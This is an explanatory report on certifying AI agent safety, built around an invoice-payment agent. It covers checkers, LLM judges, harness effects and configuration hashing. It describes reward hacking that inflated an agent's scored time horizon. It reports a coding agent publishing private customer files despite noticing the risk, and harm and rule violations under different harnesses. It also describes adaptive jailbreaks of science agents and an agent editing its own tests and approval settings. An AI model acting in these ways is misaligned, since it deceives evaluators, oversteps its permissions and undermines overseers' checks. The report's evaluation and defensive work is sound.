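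### A new family of errors

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) explains that a team learns little by testing a checker with errors the team wrote itself, because it wrote both the errors and the checker around the same failures it already had in mind.

Researchers examined a catalogue of 69 agent tasks, each with a "gate", an AI-free check that decides whether the agent's work is finished. They damaged correct work in known ways and tested whether the gate still accepted it. Early rounds found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. Typically, the gate accepted work because the thing it was supposed to check was missing. For example, a bookkeeping gate accepted deleted books because an empty ledger balances. The rule "no payment above €5,000" has the same weakness, because it holds even when the payment log fails to load.

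After repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 damaged pieces of work. All 171 came from three operations that emptied the whole file or filled it with blanks or meaningless text. Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the gates and tested them on errors that kept the structure of the work but removed its content, such as a data-processing agreement with every clause heading but no clauses. The gates accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). The team had first removed seven other cases in which the damaged work still met the stated requirement.

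The 0% rate on the first family supported an upper bound of 2.2%, but the rate on the second family was 23%. These rates describe one team's gates, and other teams' rates may differ, but the increase is a good reason to distrust a perfect score on the errors that guided the repairs.

Missing verdicts can also produce a perfect score. In an earlier round, 84 of 233 cases returned a message that the gate could not run. The calculation left them out, and the false acceptance rate looked perfect because the hard cases were no longer counted.

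### Language models as judges

A program can compare a payment with the bank ledger, but it cannot easily decide whether the invoice agent's note to the clerk explains a discrepancy properly. Testers often have a language model judge such questions. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday agent tasks, uses a model judge to score 90 of them.

Human annotators agreed with that judge on 89.9% of a sample of its decisions. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, a difference that a single agreement figure doesn't show. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, an annotator checked a judge's verdicts on 855 responses and found 112 false alarms and 2 missed violations. The judge rated 33.6% of the responses unsafe, compared with 20.7% for the annotator, so a judge like this makes an agent look less safe than it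 is. Missed violations are the dangerous error for a certificate, so readers need separate rates for missed violations and false alarms.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. Its judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a forbidden file. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log.

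Human annotators also disagree about which runs are safe. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and gave the same label in 80.0% of cases. Individual annotators agreed with the AI judge 78.1% of the time, almost as often as with each other. Some of this disagreement comes from the definition of "safe", and a better judge would not remove that part.

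Some researchers test judges before using them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepts a judge only if its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, is at least 0.70 (1 is perfect) and people reject at most 15% of its accusations of lying. The judge must meet both limits on the examples used to develop the grading prompt and on a second set, which annotators labelled only after the prompt was fixed. Each set has only 30 items, so the test screens out poor judges but doesn't measure precisely how well good ones perform.

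### Giving the judge only part of the work

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, ask how many runs a judge can decide alone while its error rate stays within a budget. The judge gives each run x a score s(x), its estimate of the probability that the agent completed the task. Runs at or below a threshold θ count as failures without human review. Runs above a second, higher threshold count as successes, and people decide the rest. For automatic rejections, the error rate is

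Pr(the agent succeeded | s(x) ≤ θ)

Gan and colleagues look for the threshold that covers the most runs while keeping this rate within the budget, with 95% confidence.

The usual calculation treats repeated attempts at a task as independent. On one set of web tasks with a 20% limit on the error rate, it let the judge decide 98% of the runs. When Gan and colleagues drew new samples of whole tasks from the same data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples, though the calculation guaranteed at most 5%.

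The replacement test accounts for the clustering of runs by task. For each of 40 candidate thresholds, it repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and computes the error rate in each draw. A threshold qualifies if the error rate exceeds the budget in at most 0.125% of draws, which is the 5% risk divided by 40. The method then uses the qualifying threshold that covers the most runs. It is an approximation and has no strict guarantee for small samples. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the error rate at the chosen threshold exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials. The strictly valid methods certified nothing on any of the seven real data sets.

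With a 10% error budget, a small judge that the team had trained for the purpose could decide 29.7% of runs in tool-use dialogues and 58.5% on live websites. Its error rates on held-out tasks were below 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, could decide 70.4% of the website runs at roughly 100 times the cost, but neither it nor Claude Sonnet 5 qualified to decide any of the tool-use runs. No judge qualified on the main set of code-repair tasks, because hidden tests decided the outcome and the judges never saw the results. A judge that reads the invoice agent's transcript without the bank ledger has much the same limitation.

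Nearly all the certified decisions were rejections. The method rarely allowed a judge to confirm successes alone, and a safety certificate consists mostly of passes. Gan and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of runs that a judge can reject automatically:

share ≈ 1.08 × (1 − π) × (2A − 1) − 0.05

Here π is the agent's success rate, and A is the probability that the untrained judge scores a random success above a random failure. For an agent that passes 290 of 300 scenarios, the formula gives a result below zero even with a perfect judge (A = 1), so there would be nothing to automate. The formula is based on only seven data sets, in which agents succeeded at most 48% of the time, and it covers task completion rather than safe behaviour. Still, it suggests that the method saves the least human work when an agent usually succeeds.

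### Passes earned by exploiting the scorer

An agent can also get credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scorer, which evaluators call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that this happened when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.4. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes humans. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

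METR was measuring capability, but the same behaviour would inflate a safety score. If the invoice agent's grader searches the note to the clerk for the word "discrepancy", an agent that puts the word in every note passes without comparing any figures. (An agent that behaves well because it recognises a test is a separate problem, since the grader then scores the run correctly.)

As a remedy, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose taking the deciding value from a source that the party under test cannot influence. They had broken this rule three times in their own software. In one case, the record of which gate had approved a piece of work was copied from the gate itself. Their planted errors could not have exposed this, because they all damaged the agent's work, not the checking software. Two AI auditors that had not written the code found the three faults.

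### What to ask the issuer

A certificate's reader usually can't rerun the tests, but she can ask for evidence about them.

| Request | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of requirements from someone other than the suite's author, with the untested ones marked |
| Planted faults | Who planted them, which kinds, and how many the suite detected when run, including a kind that nobody had used to repair the grader |
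| Held-out scenarios | Separate results on scenarios that the agent's developers had never seen |
| Scripted runs | Proof that a correct script passes and that scripts which pay every invoice, or none, fail |
| Missing verdicts | The number of runs that the grader could not score, and how they entered the pass rate |
| Human review | Error rates for a random sample of passes and, separately, of fails, from reviewers who saw the ledger |
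| Exploited scoring | The number of passes that reviewers struck out, and the score before and after |

OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples of runs in every assessment, since a new model may find shortcuts that an older one did not.

Reviewers have to check a fairly large sample of passes. Suppose they check 60 of the invoice agent's 290 passes, chosen at random, and find every one correct. At 95% confidence, up to 12 of the 290 could still be wrong. Counting the 10 recorded failures, the agent would then have 278 real passes out of 300, or 92.7%, too few for approval. To confirm the verdict, the reviewers would have to check about 115 passes without finding a mistake.

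## Does a pass still hold when the harness changes?

Suppose the manufacturer keeps the model in its invoice agent but buys a new harness. The old harness gave the model the whole invoice and all the payment rules at every step. The new one splits each invoice into sub-tasks, sends them to separate calls of the same model, and combines the answers into a decision. The finance director's certificate is based on 290 passes in 300 tests with the old harness.

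Several studies published in 2026 held the model fixed and changed the software around it. Some harnesses made almost no difference to measured safety. In others, a model that had refused nearly every harmful request complied with most of them within three tries.

### The same questions through four setups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, in the versions available in February 2026, on the same questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model's answers rely on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A combined set from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. A sycophancy benchmark tests whether it adopts an opinion because the user holds it.

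Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, and the main analysis covers 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

| Setup | What happens to a question | Safe answers, all benchmarks | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and may use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
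| Multi-agent | A second call criticises the answer, and the model may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | One call splits the question, "worker" calls answer the parts, and a last call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Under map-reduce, the models gave one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. If the invoice agent lost 7.3 points, its passes would fall from 290 to about 268, and its verdict under Tuan and Sanyal's thresholds would drop from "Approved" to "Conditional".

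The losses of 0.8 points are statistically significant, but Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than 2 points as negligible. An equivalence test checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin, and the intervals for ReAct (−1.19 to −0.30) and the multi-agent harness (−1.37 to −0.28) both do. This is stronger evidence that the losses are negligible than a test that finds no significant difference, since a test with a small sample may miss a large difference.

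Showing equivalence takes more data than many certificates contain. If the manufacturer ran 300 scenarios with each harness and got 290 passes both times, the 90% interval for the difference in pass rates would be about ±2.4 points, assuming independent runs. The manufacturer would need about 440 runs with each harness to bring that interval within the 2-point margin, even with identical pass rates. Gringras had about 15,000 answers per setup.

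### What the averages hide

Despite equivalence on average, only 4 of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark met the 2-point standard. The multi-agent harness raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. On BBQ questions that the passage leaves open, where "unknown" is correct, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. An invoice agent with a similar critic might make fewer wrong payments but send many more valid invoices to the clerk.

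Map-reduce affected the models very differently, most of all on sycophancy.

| Model | Change under map-reduce, all benchmarks (points) | Resisted sycophancy, direct | Resisted sycophancy, map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
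| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no valid data | no valid data | |

The average change in sycophancy was +0.4 points, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. A vendor who quoted the average would mislead buyers of either model. Gringras excluded Gemini's sycophancy result after finding from the records that the provider had served a different version of the model.

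Across the whole study, the choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The harness can still matter to the owner of one agent, because gains in some models and losses in others partly cancel out in the overall figure.

### Missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce often fails to pass the answer options to the workers. When Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the inputs to the splitting step contained answer-option markers. The markers appeared in only 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 worker inputs. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the last call, which saw the options, had to choose one based on their answers.

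To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. DeepSeek recovered about two-thirds of its loss and GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options therefore explain only part of the decline. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have caused some of the recovery.

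The opposite results on sycophancy may have another cause. Each sycophancy question describes the user, and the model decides which of those details to include in the sub-questions. Opus passed on the user's political leaning, values or opinions in 50% of cases, compared with 26% for Llama 4. Opus resisted sycophancy on 19% of the questions where it passed these details on and 46% of the rest. Gringras presents this as an association, since the two groups contain different questions.

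### The format of the answer

To measure the effect of answer format alone, Gringras wrote 220 items in two versions, with and without answer options, and tested five models on both.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (a control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
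| MMLU, general knowledge (a control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format also changed which model was least sycophantic. It was GPT-5.2 with multiple-choice questions, at 57.1%, and Opus with open questions, at 75.0%.

These differences of roughly 5 to 20 points are measurement effects. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on BBQ with answer options and 99.2% without them, with no retraining in between. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose a letter and a program read it. In the open version, the model wrote its own answer and a language model judged it. The experiment cannot separate a change in the model's answers from a change in how they were scored, and neither score is the model's "true" level of bias.

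The same experiment included a harness that gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. With multiple-choice questions, it got 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100, the same as direct prompting. With open questions, it got 837, while direct prompting got 843. Extra calls made little overall difference when each call saw the full question.

If the new harness left the payment rules out of a sub-task, the invoice agent's model could approve a payment it should have stopped. The manufacturer can check for this by logging each call to the model and confirming that it includes the rules and the relevant records. A drop in score caused by missing answer options would reveal little about the agent's work, because suppliers' invoices don't come with answer options.

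### How far these results extend

Gringras tested simple versions of common harness designs on questions that each need one answer. ReAct had no access to outside systems, and only 3,517 of 14,441 logged runs used any tool. ReAct's near-zero effect is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can move money. The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and Gringras makes no claim about dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception.

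One of the six models, Opus 4.6, was also the main tool for building the test software. With Opus's results excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points but is still clear, while the small effects of the other two harnesses are no longer significant. Gringras asks for an independent replication with software built using another model.

### Science agents on unchanged models

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether a harness built for scientific work weakens refusals. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic, to four GPT models and to five science agents built on each model. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer for three of the models. "Direct" means at least one of three attempts at the plain request succeeded. "Adaptive" means an attacking program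 kept rewording the request in response to earlier replies.

| Setup | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-6-Luna, direct | GPT-5.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 2% | 60% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 4% | 60% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 4% | 56% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 2% | 54% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 4% | 38% |

A certificate for GPT-5.2 alone would have been roughly accurate for STELLA, at least on plain requests, but inaccurate for DrugAgent. Loss of general ability does not explain the pattern. With GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent and DrugAgent both produced more harmful answers, but ChemToolAgent raised accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 62% to 68%, while DrugAgent lowered it to 28%.

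GPT-6-Luna resisted direct requests well in every harness, but the success rate of adaptive attacks rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. A test that used only direct requests would have missed this increase.

The jump for GPT-5.5 from 2% to as much as 60% deserves some caution. Putting the requests in the past tense got harmful answers from the bare model in 26% of cases, so the 2% probably understates how easily the bare model could be broken. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per setup because of its cost. They also used GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, for all three judges. The DrugAgent result with GPT-5.2 is more reliable because it appears without any attack and across three runs.

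### Coding agents and verified harm

An agent may have a low harm rate only because it is too incompetent to do damage. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that needs the same skills. A risky task counts only if the agent completes its twin in all four runs. It is then scored as harmful if the agent causes the damage in any of four runs of the risky task. Programs verify the damage from files, logs and server records. The study covers 11 models and five harnesses in 51 combinations.

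The model GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness, and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. It completed 96.2% of the twins in both. The eligible tasks can differ between harnesses, but each set contains about 204 of the 212 tasks, so at most eight tasks in either set are missing from the other. GLM-5.3 caused harm on about 99 more tasks in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, far more than that mismatch could produce.

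Other models varied less. Qwen3.8-Max ranged from 18.7% to 33.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 20.9% to 28.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 56.5% to 63.6%. Feng, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for strong models because changing it more often changes whether a given task ends in harm. The overall rates give this less support, since the weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, ranged from 89.4% to 97.7%, about as wide a range as Opus 4.8's.

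A transcript suggests one way a harness can lead a model to act unsafely. Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has "completely resolved" the request. In a run with Kimi-K3, the user asked for customer support files to be downloadable without a login. The model noted that this would expose private data and considered stopping, but concluded that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and published the change. In another run with the same setup, it interpreted the instructions differently and stopped. One transcript cannot show that this wording caused GLM-5.3's high rate.

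### Rules broken along the way

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for violations during a run, such as opening a customer record outside the task. Their framework, HarnessAudit, checks hidden logs of tool use, access to files and records, and messages between agents. The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Each configuration gets an adherence score, where 1 means no violations.

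Three models ran in both OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and their own developer's harness. GPT-5.4's rule adherence fell from 0.53 in OpenClaw to 0.34 in Codex. In Anthropic's Claude Code, adherence rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.38 to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models completed more of their tasks in the developer's harness. A buyer therefore can't assume that an agent will follow more of its rules because it completes more tasks or runs in its developer's harness.

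Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lower score to the much larger number of actions it took in Codex. More actions give an agent more chances to break a rule, so the lower score partly reflects how much work the harness allows. The adherence scores come from fixed checks, so they are more dependable than the study's overall safety scores, which also rely on GPT-5.4 as a judge. The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results table shows 0.41.

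### Could one harness make different models safe?

If a harness can make a model's behaviour worse, a well-designed one might make several models behave acceptably. *The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five vendors on 146 questions about public services in South Australia, including court procedure and mental-health crises. With only a prompt, refusal rates ranged from 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini to 97.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, a spread of 95.9 percentage points. With a common harness, the spread narrowed to 21.9 points.

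The harness has three layers. Before the model answers, a policy gate gives it instructions based on the question's risk. A source layer limits searches to 951 approved government sources. A response contract makes the model fill in fixed fields, including whether it refuses, which sources it cites and whether a person should take over. Searching for sources alone narrowed the spread only to 35–38 points.

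Besides making the models refuse equally often, the harness improved all ten models' scores on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary refusals. Opus refused 92.9% of harmless low-risk questions without the harness and none with it. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, had the best combined score.

Even with the harness, the models often refused different questions. Agreement between two models can be measured as the number of questions both refused divided by the number at least one refused. With the harness, average agreement rose from 0.186 to 0.326, so a typical pair both refused only about a third of the questions that either refused. Part of the narrowing also came from one extreme result, Opus's score without the harness. Leaving out that score reduces the narrowing from a factor of 4.4 to 2.66.

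The policy gate raises a larger doubt because the benchmark supplied the risk information for each question. In real use, someone or something has to recognise the risk first and may get it wrong. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report that the gain in agreement reversed on the 103 questions that did not trigger the gate. The study therefore shows what a harness can do when the dangerous questions have already been identified.

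When the model changes, a pass can still hold for rules that the harness enforces in its own code, such as a €5,000 limit in the payment tool. Testers can send the tool forbidden payments without using a model, and the result holds for any model, provided the agent has no other way to pay. Noticing a suspicious delivery record depends on the model's judgement, so that has to be tested with the model and harness together. A certificate could list these two kinds of claim separately, so that replacing the model would not void the claims about the payment tool.

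### A harness for each kind of claim

Even for the same model, the right harness depends on the claim being tested. In its May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes tests of capability, tests of safeguards and tests for comparison. It asks testers to fit the harness to the purpose and to report how many attempts and how much time and computing they allowed. The examples below apply the distinction to the invoice agent.

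| Claim | Suitable harness | Budget to state | Example (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model could do if someone tried hard | The strongest the testers can build | Attempts, time and computing for each task | Can the model forge an invoice that deceives the clerk? |
| Safeguards: whether the protections work | The one in use, with its protections on | How many tries the attacker gets, and with what tools | How often does hidden text in an invoice redirect a payment? |
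| Comparison: which of two systems does better | The same for both when comparing models | The same limits for both | Which of two models makes fewer wrong payments? |

A weak harness can make a model look incapable when it only lacked the right tools. That error is serious if the test is used to claim that the model cannot do something dangerous. A test of safeguards needs the protections the product actually uses, because results from a stronger or weaker set would apply to a different product. When a test compares systems, a difference in harness or budget could produce the whole result.

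In the coding study, a company choosing the safer of two models would make opposite choices depending on the harness. In Mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 68.4%. In Codex, GLM-5.3 did worse, at 77.0% compared with 70.4%. Mini-SWE-agent also had a limit of 40 model calls on most tasks, which may explain part of its difference from the other harnesses.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to an average of 50% of direct requests per run, but 72% of requests got at least one harmful answer within three tries.

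The invoice agent's certificate is mainly a claim about safeguards, so the manufacturer should test the harness it actually uses.

### Which parts of a harness matter

Replacing a whole harness is clearly a material change. Most companies alter one part at a time, though, and there is less evidence on changes to individual parts.

Changing the instructions inside a harness can have large effects. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls at four and made the instructions to check for bias progressively stricter. The strictest version lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Strict instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six, by up to 18.7 points. These results are descriptive, without significance tests, but their consistent direction suggests that a company should retest after any rewrite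 of an internal prompt, even one meant to improve safety.

The way a harness divides work also matters. On the same 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a LangChain version whose workers also saw the original question lost only 4. When Liu and colleagues compared single agents with teams, adherence to tool-use rules fell from 0.91 for single agents to 0.64 for teams, and adherence to rules on files and records fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Each team member has its own permissions, which gives teams more rules to break, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork.

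The effect of adding or removing a single tool is unsettled. Lee and colleagues switched off the external tools or the memory in STELLA, and the tools in Biomni, then repeated the adaptive attack on two models. The number of successful attacks rose or fell by only one to three out of 50. With one run per setup, differences this small could be chance. The results also can't be generalised to a tool that makes new kinds of harm possible, such as access to a bank account.

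Permissions need their own tests. Feng, Xiong and colleagues turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and built-in isolation in Codex so that agents could work without interruption. Their harm rates therefore apply to these products only with those protections off. These studies also don't isolate the effect of retry settings, which could affect whether a dropped connection causes a payment agent to make a second transfer.

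There is a strong case for retesting the agent with the manufacturer's new harness, which changes how the agent divides its work and what information each call receives, and probably adds new internal instructions. The 290 passes remain a record of what the old configuration did. The tests of the €5,000 limit can still count for the new harness if the payment tool is unchanged and remains the only route to the bank.

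## How can a certificate be tied to one version of the model and harness?

The testers ran 300 scenarios on one configuration of the invoice agent. Months later, the finance director wants to know whether the agent now paying her suppliers still has that configuration. Its version number is weak evidence, because staff can edit a prompt or a permission without changing the number.

Undocumented differences between harnesses can greatly change a model's measured behaviour. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a preliminary result from OpenAI. In one evaluation, the measured tendency of OpenAI's models to attack systems outside their task could be more than 100 times lower in a production harness than in the research set-up. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies only to that evaluation.

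### What a hash is

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 value of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same values. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so two files with the same value are almost certainly identical.

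A hash doesn't show how much has changed or whether the change matters. Correcting a typo and deleting a payment limit both produce a new value that looks unrelated to the old one.

### A fingerprint for the invoice agent

The testers start by listing everything that could affect the agent's behaviour. Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components, and the table shows how these apply to the invoice agent.

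| Component | Entry for the invoice agent (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | The sequence of steps from reading an invoice to paying it, and when to stop |
| Context and memory | Which records each model call receives, and how long the agent keeps notes |
| Tool and action interfaces | Code, description and input format of the bank, order and email tools |
| Operational knowledge | The payment rules in the system prompt |
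| Sandboxing | Network access to the bank and the order database only |
| Permission model | Payments up to €5,000 go through automatically; changes to bank details are forbidden |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | The check for duplicate payments, and the logs |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries after a dropped connection, and time limits |

Gertler and colleagues treat sandboxing and permissions separately because either can fail while the other works. A sandbox could limit the invoice agent to the bank and the order database, and the agent could still make a payment that nobody authorised. Their evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents, and they hypothesise that the components extend to other kinds of agent.

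The testers also record the model, its sampling settings (which control how it chooses among likely next words) and any safeguards outside the harness, such as a provider's filter for harmful requests. A company that runs its own model can hash the weights, the numbers that training produced, but one that rents a model can usually record only the provider's name for it.

Next, the testers put the list in a standard form. Two files that name the same tools in a different order have different hashes, so a harmless reordering would look like a change. *AgentHub* (2025), a design for a public registry of agents, converts each agent's manifest, the file that lists its components, to a standard form before hashing it.

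The testers then hash each component and hash the list of those hashes to get a single value for the whole configuration. Suppose someone later shortens the description of the payment tool from "Pays an invoice that matches its order" to "Pays an invoice". The model reads this description when it decides whether to use the tool, so the edit could affect which invoices it pays. The table shows the first eight characters of each hash, and all the values are invented.

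| Part of the configuration | At certification | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and sampling settings | 91c4e07a | 91c4e07a |
| System prompt | 5be2136f | 5be2136f |
| Tool code | d07f48b1 | d07f48b1 |
| Tool descriptions and input formats | 3a96c5e2 | **f4180b7d** |
| Permissions and sandbox | c83d20f6 | c83d20f6 |
| Safeguards | 07ea91d4 | 07ea91d4 |
| Remaining harness code and settings | b25c6e38 | b25c6e38 |
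| Whole configuration | 6d2fb913 | **a85e3c40** |

The last row shows that something has changed, and the rows above it show where. With only a single hash of the whole configuration, the manufacturer would have to search for the difference.

The certificate records hashes of the configuration, the scenario suite and the test results. Recording the suite's hash prevents a vendor from quietly substituting an easier suite afterwards. Nobody compares this hash at run time, because the suite is not part of the running agent.

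The issuer then signs the certificate. A digital signature is a value computed from the certificate's text with a private key that only the issuer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the issuer signed exactly this text. Without a signature, someone who altered the agent could also write the new hash into the certificate.

At run time, a program recomputes the hash of the agent's configuration and compares it with the signed value. The program should run outside the agent, for example in a gateway in front of the bank, and block payments if the values differ. If the harness reported its own hash, a modified harness could keep reporting the old one.

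Checking once at the start of a run isn't enough. In a "rug-pull" attack, someone changes a tool after a company has approved it, and the tool remains trusted. Some agents also edit their own tools and settings while they work. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. Each edit may not look alarming alone, but together they weaken the checks and widen the agent's authority. Comparing the hash before every payment would expose all three edits if the fingerprint includes the tests and permission settings.

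A matching fingerprint proves only that the agent has the configuration the testers examined. An agent that failed 60 of its 300 test scenarios would match its fingerprint, as would one that failed none. Deciding whether the agent is safe enough to pay suppliers still requires looking at the test results.

### A certificate bound to an agent's tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, has worked out a certificate of this kind in detail. (This is not the Zhou who measured repeated runs.) It extends X.509, the certificate format used by secure websites, and has these fields:

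| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Identifiers of the agent and its issuer, and the agent's public key |
| Model binding | Provider, model and version |
| Skills manifest | Identifier, version, hash and permissions of every tool |
| Trust constraints | The most sensitive credentials the agent may use, how far it may delegate, which models it may use, and a rate limit |
| Reproducibility commitment | Whether a repeat run should give identical output, similar output, or neither |
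| Validity | Start and end dates |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over the other fields |

The tool hash is

H = SHA-256(canonical{(toolᵢ, versionᵢ, hashᵢ, permissionsᵢ)})

where "canonical" means the standard form described above. When the agent asks for a credential, such as the bank login, a verifier makes four checks. It traces the signatures back to a trusted issuer and confirms that each delegation narrowed the agent's authority. It recomputes H from the tools the agent has now. It checks that the agent may use a credential this sensitive, and finally that nobody has revoked the certificate. If any check fails, the agent does not get the credential.

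The published procedure doesn't check whether the certificate has expired or whether the model in use is the certified one, although Zhou's test system does check the model. A company that adopted the procedure would have to add both checks.

Verifying a certificate took about 0.1 milliseconds on a laptop, while a typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a trial with five cooperating agents, the system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. By the zero-failure formula, 90 clean runs are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%. Zhou also designed the defence, so attacks chosen by someone else would test it better.

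Zhou separates an agent's capabilities from its run-time context. Capabilities are the model, tools and permissions, which determine what the agent can do. They rarely change, and any change voids the certificate until a person approves the change. Context includes things such as the user's instructions, the conversation and the agent's memories. It changes all the time, so Zhou leaves it out of the hash and records it in a tamper-evident log. The invoice agent could therefore process new invoices under the same certificate, but adding a tool would void it.

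The system prompt doesn't fit neatly into either the model or the harness, and none of the certificate's fields contains it. But it includes the invoice agent's payment rules, and Gringras found that rewording such instructions can change a model's answers. A certificate for the invoice agent should therefore include a hash of the prompt.

Another gap is that the issuer can hash a tool's code only if the source is open. For a closed tool, it can hash only the public description, meaning the name, version and input format. Suppose the manufacturer uses an outside service to look up suppliers' bank accounts. The service's owner makes its name matching more tolerant, and a search for "Meyer" now returns the account of "Meier". The agent pays the wrong company, but the hash still matches because the description hasn't changed.

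Zhou expects replay, which repeats recorded work and compares the outputs, to detect such changes when they affect behaviour. That works only if one of the two outputs dates from before the change, because two runs that both use the altered service can produce the same wrong account. The manufacturer would do better to send the service a fixed set of queries every day and compare the answers with those from the certification tests.

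*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "certificate" in a weaker sense. Its "behavior certificate" lists the tools, files and other resources an agent may use, and software enforces that list while the agent runs. The developer can issue the certificate, or a company can sign one itself after an inspection. It limits what the agent can do but doesn't require a scenario suite or a pass mark.

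### Is the running model the certified one?

The manufacturer can hash its own prompts and tools, but the model usually runs on a provider's servers. To show which version of the model is running, the manufacturer can choose from three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version label | Which version the provider claims to serve | The provider | The label can stay the same when the model changes |
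| Hardware attestation | Which measured software ran on protected hardware | The provider and the chip maker | The measurement may not include the model |
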